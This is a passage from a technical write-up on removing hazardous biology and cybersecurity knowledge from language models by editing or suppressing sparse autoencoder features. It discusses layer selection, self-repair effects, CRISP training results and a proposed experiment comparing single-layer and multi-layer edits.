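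The sizes of these losses are uncertain, with a standard deviation across four runs of about 20 percentage points for each of the largest, although random directions at the same layers did far less damage. The pattern also did not hold in every case. On Parity and the permutation task, the two peaks coincided in Pythia-160M, and in Mamba-130M no layer had a loss clearly above that from random directions. A refitted probe recovers the target after a single direction is removed, so the experiment measures how fragile each layer is to an edit, not how much it depends on the information.

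Part of the gap comes from how the best layer is defined. Pythia-160M's probe is close to its ceiling from layer 6 onwards, so tiny differences decide which layer ranks first. When Jiang names a single layer elsewhere in the paper, he or she takes the shallowest one whose accuracy is within half a percentage point of the maximum. In Pythia-160M, this rule gives a layer between 6 and 10, depending on the run, and the most damaging layer is within that range. In Mamba-130M, it gives layers 20 to 23, while the most damaging layer is 19. The first layer where a target becomes fully readable is therefore a much better candidate than the last.

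An earlier result about factual recall also weakens the case for choosing a layer by patching alone. Hase and colleagues (2023) studied causal tracing, a form of activation patching that locates the layers where a model seems to recall a fact. According to Jiang's summary, the location did not predict which layer was best to edit. Hase and colleagues edited weights, so the result applies to SAE features only by analogy.

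### Running a small sweep

Probing and patching can shorten the list of layers to try, but only editing several of them will show which is best. A sweep for one topic could work as follows:

1. **Choose four to six layers.** Fit a probe for the topic at every layer and find the shallowest one within half a point of the best. Include that layer, two or three before it and one after it. Layer 3 is worth adding in Gemma-2-2B because so many published results use it.
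2. **Select features afresh at each layer.** Use the same rule and the same number of features everywhere, then read what they fire on. If the top features at a layer represent words like "mirror", drop the layer.
3. **Find the strength that does equal damage.** Keep the reconstruction error, and express each edit's size as a share of the typical length of h at that layer. Raise the strength until the edit reaches a fixed limit, such as a loss of one percentage point on MMLU or a set amount of added loss, and compare the layers there. Repeat with random features.
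4. **Confirm the choice on new questions.** Pick the layer on half of the questions and report its score on the other half.
5. **Refit probes at the edited layer and at several later ones.** Include the last token of each question, since the model may have moved the answer there.

Differences between layers have to be fairly large to be distinguishable from noise. On 261 questions, half of the 522 WMDP-Bio questions that gemma-2-2b-it reliably answers, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The best layer may also depend on the intervention, as it did for Goyal and colleagues' two triggers in Gemma-2-2B, so a layer chosen by a sweep with one intervention may not be the best for another.

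The probes in the last step should test for the knowledge itself, for example by separating true statements about virology from false ones. A probe for the topic could succeed just by detecting the mark that a clamp leaves. There are four possible results:

| Edited layer | Later layers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readable | Other features or the reconstruction error still carry the target. More features, or projection, may help more than a new layer. |
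| Readable | Not readable | The target remains at the edited layer, but later layers do not pass it on in a form that the probe can read. Someone with access to the activations could still recover it. |
| Not readable | Readable | Later layers have rebuilt the target, or the edit left a trace that the first probe could not detect. One edit at this layer is not enough. |
| Not readable | Not readable | The edit may have removed the target from this layer onwards. |

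The model's answers help to check each explanation. If the model still answers correctly when every probe fails, the next step is to try a nonlinear probe or a probe at other tokens.

A strong edit can also scramble later activations so badly that no probe works on them. To check for this, researchers can fit a second set of probes for something the edit should not have affected, such as whether a statement about history is true. If those probes fail too, the result in the last row of the table suggests damage rather than clean removal.

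## Intervening at several layers

An edit at one layer leaves every later layer free to add the target back. Suppose layer 3 writes an attribute into the residual stream with strength 1.0, layer 7 reads it, and layer 8 writes it again with strength 0.6, using other evidence. If each edit deletes all of the attribute present where it acts, these amounts remain:

| Edit | Input to layer 7 | Between layers 8 and 10 | After layer 10 |
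|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| After layer 5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After layer 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| After layers 5 and 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The edit after layer 5 hides the attribute from layer 7, but a probe can read it again from layer 8 onwards. The edit after layer 10 alone comes too late, because layer 7 may already have used the attribute to write an answer in some other direction. Even with both edits, 0.6 remains between layers 8 and 10, where a probe could find it and layers 9 and 10 could use it. Moving the second edit to just after layer 8 would prevent this, but the researcher would have to know that the attribute returns there.

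Editing layer 5 doesn't change the 0.6 that layer 8 writes. A model can also respond to the edit. Some components normally counteract the target, and they do so less when it is removed, so the output changes less than expected. This is one form of self-repair, the tendency of later parts of a model to offset the loss of an earlier part. The two mechanisms call for different remedies.

### How later layers write the target again

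Later layers can restore an attribute that was removed at an earlier layer. Zeroing and clamping miss any token where the encoder fails to detect the feature, and attention heads in later layers can copy the attribute from those tokens. Later layers can also infer it from correlated features. If an edit removes gender from a biography of someone called Maria, the activations still encode the name, and a later layer can infer gender from it.

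The researcher could also delete the features for first names, but other tasks depend on them. A second edit, at a layer after the model has made the inference, would delete the conclusion and leave the name intact. This is probably the best argument for editing several layers.

The same problem arises in image generators. *ESSI* (2026) describes a method that removes a concept's SAE features at one block of a generator and then tests the raw activations there with a probe. The probe can detect the concept from features that the edit missed. Later blocks and the text prompt can still restore the concept, so the final test of removal uses the generated images.

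In the example, where the edit is made after layer 5, refitted probes would fail after layers 5, 6 and 7 but succeed after layer 8, so a second edit belongs after layer 8.

### From the Hydra effect to counterweights

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport someone plays. They ablated an attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the score of the model's preferred answer. When they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the score more, and late MLP blocks, which had been lowering the score, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

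McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate the two responses. A component x carries a signal u, and the output is y = x + f, where f comes from a later component:

- An eraser has f = −x, so y is always 0.
- A backup has f = 0 while x is intact and f = u when x is missing, so y is always u.

Deleting x doesn't change the output with either the eraser or the backup, so ablation can't distinguish them. But they differ completely in leakage, because the output contains all the information about u with the backup and none with the eraser.

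In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the gap between the change in the correct token's score and the change in the head's own contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads, but it was partial and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

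Part of the effect comes from the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream's vector, so normalisation scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this offsets 30% of a head's contribution on average. Zeroing SAE features probably has a similar effect, but it hardly changes multiple-choice accuracy, because the final rescaling multiplies all the answers' scores by about the same factor. A strong negative clamp can lengthen the vector instead, which would scale the other contributions down.

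Some of the compensation after a deletion comes from neurons that normally cancel part of an earlier component's output. Suppose an early component adds x to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Deleting the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the most important of these neurons offset at least a tenth of one head's contribution in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons involved change with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a researcher could not prevent this compensation by adding a short, fixed list of neurons to the edit.

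Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues propose one for the components they studied, using the dose scale described earlier. They first found one or two neurons in each of four models that carried just over half of the model's judgement that a statement is true or false. They then varied the dose λ given to these core neurons and measured how much each later component supported the correct judgement:

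E(λ) = own + γλ

Here own is the component's support when the core gives no signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. Take a component with own = 1 and γ = −3. In the unedited model, where λ = 1, it contributes −2, so it opposes the correct judgement. With the core's signal removed (λ = 0) it contributes 1, and with the signal reversed (λ = −1) it contributes 4. After an ablation, the component would look like a backup that had switched on, even though its response to the core had not changed.

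Of 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. γ was negative in 52 of these, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, and the other 16 passed on the core's signal. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two new doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model must name the right person, seven of the ten heads that the ablation could affect followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

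The opposition also appeared before any ablation. One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B lowered the margin for the correct judgement by 2.1 in the unedited model, but raised it by up to 3.9 as the core's signal weakened and reversed. This is good evidence, at least on this task, against the idea that the neuron acts only after damage. Ahmad and colleagues tested only true-or-false judgements, read at one token, and picked components whose outputs correspond to words about truth or falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere.

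This kind of opposition seems to occur throughout the model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Gemma and Llama 3, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, with a typical cosine of −0.15 to −0.3. If the two vectors are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the layer cancels a fifth of the previous layer's output. Because the cancellation grows with that output, Patrawala and colleagues suggest that it helps explain why steering a model with SAE features takes such extreme values. GPT-2 does not show the pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the self-repair that others found in that model.

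### What may carry over to SAE features

These experiments removed attention layers, heads or neurons, not SAE features. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether removing features also causes a Hydra effect. There is some reason to expect one. A later neuron responds only to the vector it receives, so if zeroing a feature changes that vector in the same way as ablating a head, the neuron will respond in the same way.

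Unlike a head, a feature in the residual stream combines the contributions of all earlier layers. Zeroing it also removes what backup heads before the edit had written through that feature, so only later components can compensate. The size of the edit matters too. Ahmad and colleagues claim that their law holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and beyond −1 the responses level off. Zeroing a sparse feature is at the edge of this range, and a clamp to −20 is far outside it. If counterweights can offset only a limited change, a strong clamp would exceed that limit, which may be another reason that clamping changes answers when zeroing does not.

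An edit can look less effective than it is if it also silences a later neuron that was counteracting the removed feature. Suppose one biology feature adds 1.0 to the score of a correct answer, a second adds 0.5, and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response to the first. The total is 0.8. Zeroing the first feature also silences the neuron, so 0.5 remains, or 63% of the original score. Without the neuron, the same edit would have lowered the score from 1.5 to 0.5, leaving 33%. In both cases, the remaining 0.5 comes entirely from the second feature, which the researcher did not edit. A second edit at a later layer is the natural remedy when later layers write the removed information back, but here it would help only if it removed the second feature's contribution.

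Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads in different layers can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. If an edit removed that head's output, the signal would be missing and a later head would do the job. Because the edit itself would cause this rewriting, a probe on the unedited model would not reveal where it would happen. Models outside language may have similar spare capacity, since Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, found overlapping computations across the layers of models that make predictions from tables.

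### Training the model to suppress features at several layers

Instead of editing activations at several layers every time the model runs, researchers can train the weights so that the features stay off. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, did this with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For biology, their forget set consists of abstracts on expert-level virology and their retain set of abstracts on general biology. This makes the features more specific to virology than a comparison with Wikipedia would. At each chosen layer, they select features in two steps:

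1. Count the tokens on which each feature is active in each set, and keep the k features with the largest excess in the forget set.
2. Of these, keep the features whose total activation on the forget set is at least three times that on the retain set.

They then train the model to minimise

loss = 0.01 × suppression + 0.99 × retention + 0.01 × coherence

Suppression is the average activation of the selected features on the forget set, plus a multiple of the average activation of all features. Retention is the squared distance between the new and original activations on the retain set. Both are averaged over the chosen layers. Coherence is the same distance at the last layer, measured on 20 short harmless explanations of the subject. It is meant to keep the model's writing fluent.

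For Gemma, the best configuration suppressed features at every second layer from 4 to 14. For Llama, it used every second layer from 4 to 28 for biology and from 4 to 18 for cybersecurity. Training changed only layers 3 to 9, using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights. The later layers keep their original weights, so if one of them writes a selected feature again, training can lower the loss only by changing that layer's input. A loss at a single layer would not penalize features that are written again in later layers.

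Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with RMU and with ELM, a fine-tuning method that makes the model treat the dangerous topic like a harmless one. Each method had 200 configurations to choose from. The biology column covers high school and college biology, and an AI model graded fluency from 0 to 2 on prompts about the topic:

| Model | Method | WMDP-Bio | Biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
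| Gemma-2-2B | Unedited | 55.26% | 55.27% | 46.30% | 1.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ELM | 27.80% | 40.54% | 35.80% | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 27.79% | 48.77% | 42.77% | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CRISP | 29.67% | 54.45% | 46.33% | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unedited | 68.29% | 76.81% | 61.15% | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ELM | 41.44% | 62.17% | 55.31% | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 34.54% | 67.75% | 59.50% | 0.56 |
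| Llama-3.1-8B | CRISP | 30.93% | 74.13% | 60.28% | 0.77 |

CRISP's advantage is more in limiting side effects than in removing knowledge. Gemma scores near chance after any of the three methods, and with about 640 test questions the differences between them are roughly one standard error. But RMU lowered Gemma's score on ordinary biology by 6.5 points, while CRISP lowered it by less than one. Earlier SAE studies could not detect this kind of damage with the four MMLU subjects they used.

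The cybersecurity results are closer. CRISP reached 27.26% in Gemma and 29.38% in Llama, against 28.67% and 33.70% for RMU. The accuracies on ordinary computer science are all whole percentages, which suggests a test of only 100 questions, so the small differences there mean little. Ashuach and colleagues combine removal, side effects and fluency into an overall score, which is not a good measure of removal because the unedited Gemma scores 52.57 on cybersecurity, higher than any of the three unlearned versions.

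These results do not show that several layers are better than one, because Ashuach and colleagues did not try a single layer. They tried two sets of layers for each model, and the smaller set had six. They also do not report scores for each set with everything else held fixed.

### Leakage after a change to the weights

Users cannot simply switch off a change to the weights, as they could an edit that acts while the model runs. This matters most to a developer who wants to publish a model's weights, but changing the weights offers little protection when the original weights are already public, as Gemma's are.

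The knowledge CRISP targets may still be in the model, because CRISP doesn't change Gemma's layers from 10 onwards. Copying the original model's residual stream into the CRISP model after layer 9, at every token, would therefore make the two models give identical answers. The copied activations might supply some of the facts, as in the restoration tests by Jang and colleagues, but any facts stored in the later weights have survived.

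Facts may also survive in the activations. The suppression loss stops pushing on a feature once its encoder output is zero, which requires only that eᵢ · h + aᵢ falls to zero or below. Training can achieve this by moving a small part of the target below the encoder's cut-off, into the reconstruction error, or by moving it into features that were not selected. The penalty on all features only weakly discourages the second route. The removal would then look successful in the original SAE even though a refitted probe could still detect the target. Ashuach and colleagues did not fit probes or try to retrain the knowledge, and they acknowledge that information may remain.

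A weight change can be as superficial as a runtime edit. In the toy networks of *Hidden not Deleted*, further training of the output weights and biases suppressed a feature's output, but moving a single bias back towards its old value could restore that output.

A low score after training at several layers can also be a sign of damage to the model. In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, Seo and Kim trained LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by filling in masked text over several rounds, to shrink its activations along the decoder directions of 64 cybersecurity features at each of layers 16, 24 and 30. At a high strength, this lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.03% to 26.82%, and on MMLU from 64.61% to 60.34%. Training on 64 random directions per layer also lowered the cybersecurity score, to 32.36%, which is about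 two thirds of the drop from the selected directions. The model returned nothing for 91 of 100 cybersecurity prompts after training on the selected directions, and for 90 after training on the random ones.

### The costs of editing more layers

Each extra edit has side effects. If the chosen features at each of six layers fire on 1% of ordinary tokens, the edits affect between 1% and 6% of ordinary tokens, depending on how often features at different layers fire on the same ones. Heavy overlap is likely when the features represent the same topic, but then the same tokens are edited at several layers.

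Dropping the reconstruction error already degrades a model's predictions at one layer, and it degrades them more when repeated at several. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, trained SAE-like networks that predict the next layer's activations from a few active features. Replacing GPT-2 Large's activations with these predictions at a single layer shifted its next-token predictions by 0.046 nats on average. Doing so at every layer at once shifted them by 0.083 nats, raised perplexity by 6.8%, and lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by 2.2 percentage points. The degradation grew much less than the number of layers, but it occurred before any feature had been edited. Keeping the reconstruction error at each layer avoids this degradation.

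An early edit also changes the input to a later SAE, and a strong clamp can stop the later edit from working at all. In the earlier example, if the attribute has the same direction at every layer and is clamped to −2 after layer 5, the 0.6 that layer 8 adds brings it to −1.4. The feature is inactive in the layer 10 SAE when this value is negative, so a clamp that acts only where the feature is active does nothing. A refitted probe can still distinguish −1.4 from the −2 of a clamped token where layer 8 added nothing. If the first edit had set the feature to zero, layer 10 would have received 0.6, and the second edit could have removed it.

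One precaution is to choose the later layer's features with the earlier edit in place. Another is to use SAEs built for intervening at several layers, such as those in *ReSAE*, though their SAEBench scores were mixed.

Matching features between layers is harder than it sounds, because each SAE has its own dictionary. Kaneko and colleagues measure the link between feature i at one layer and feature j at the next by multiplying one's decoder direction with the other's encoder vector:

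Mⱼᵢ = eⱼ(next layer) · dᵢ(this layer)

A large value means that feature i's output tends to activate feature j. With ordinary SAEs in GPT-2 Large, a feature's five strongest links made up only 23% of its total link strength. Kaneko and colleagues raised this to 55% by training each layer's features to predict the next layer's.

Even then, some features had no clear successor. A feature that fires on praise such as "highly recommended" stayed recognisable from layer 14 to layer 17, but one for reported speech split into a feature for what someone said and another for who said it. Others merged, and one for local syntax faded out. A language model compared 50 features with their strongest matches and judged that 72% of the pairs represented the same concept. The figure was 48% for SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, and 2% for random pairs. If mistakes were independent at each step,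 a 72% success rate would leave about a one in five chance of still following the same concept after five layers. Selecting features afresh at each layer, as CRISP does, avoids this problem, but the selected features may cover different parts of the topic at different layers.

Edits at several layers are also hard to compare fairly with an edit at one, because the same strength per layer adds up to a stronger intervention. Kaneko and colleagues faced a related problem when they steered models towards positive sentiment or truthful answers with different kinds of features at every layer. They adjusted each method until it shifted the next-token predictions by 0.05 nats per token relative to the same method without steering. At that setting, their features had the largest effect in 15 of 16 model-task combinations.

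For removal, this matching should use ordinary text, since a large change in the model's output on virology questions is what the researcher wants.

### An experiment that would compare one layer with several

A literature search found no study that compares one layer with several using the same features and the same test of leakage. Wang and colleagues edited six layers, but only one at a time. Seo and Kim's work with LLaDA comes closest. At a low strength, training on three layers gave 41.17% on cybersecurity and 63.64% on MMLU. An exploratory run with only layer 16 at the same strength setting gave 40.21% and 63.72%, so the single layer did at least as well. However, that run used a newly trained SAE and a single random seed, and the same setting doesn't give the same total penalty, because the loss adds up the penalties from all the layers.

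A direct test could use Gemma-2-2B, which has ready-made SAEs at every layer:

1. Pick an early and a later layer, such as 7 and 12. At each, rank the virology features once, on the unedited model, and use these rankings throughout.
2. Zero the top 20 features at layer 7, then at layer 12, then at both, keeping the reconstruction error. Also zero the top 40 at layer 7 alone, since editing both layers removes 40 features in total.
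3. Replace the layer 12 features with random ones that fire equally often, to measure how much of any gain comes from disturbing the model a second time.
4. After every layer from 7 onwards, refit a probe that separates true statements about virology from false ones. Test the outputs on WMDP-Bio in all 24 orderings.
5. Repeat with the number of features adjusted so that every version adds the same loss on ordinary biology text.

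The fourth step would show whether later layers add the knowledge back, and whether the edit at layer 12 then removes it. The fifth would show whether editing one layer or two removes more of the knowledge for the same total damage.

The researcher could measure self-repair by repeating the layer 7 edit while holding the outputs of all later layers at their values from the unedited model. Any change in the answer's score then comes directly from the edit. If the score changes less when the later layers run normally, they are compensating for the edit. A probe on the compensating layers' outputs could help show whether they are supplying the knowledge again or have only stopped lowering the answer's score.
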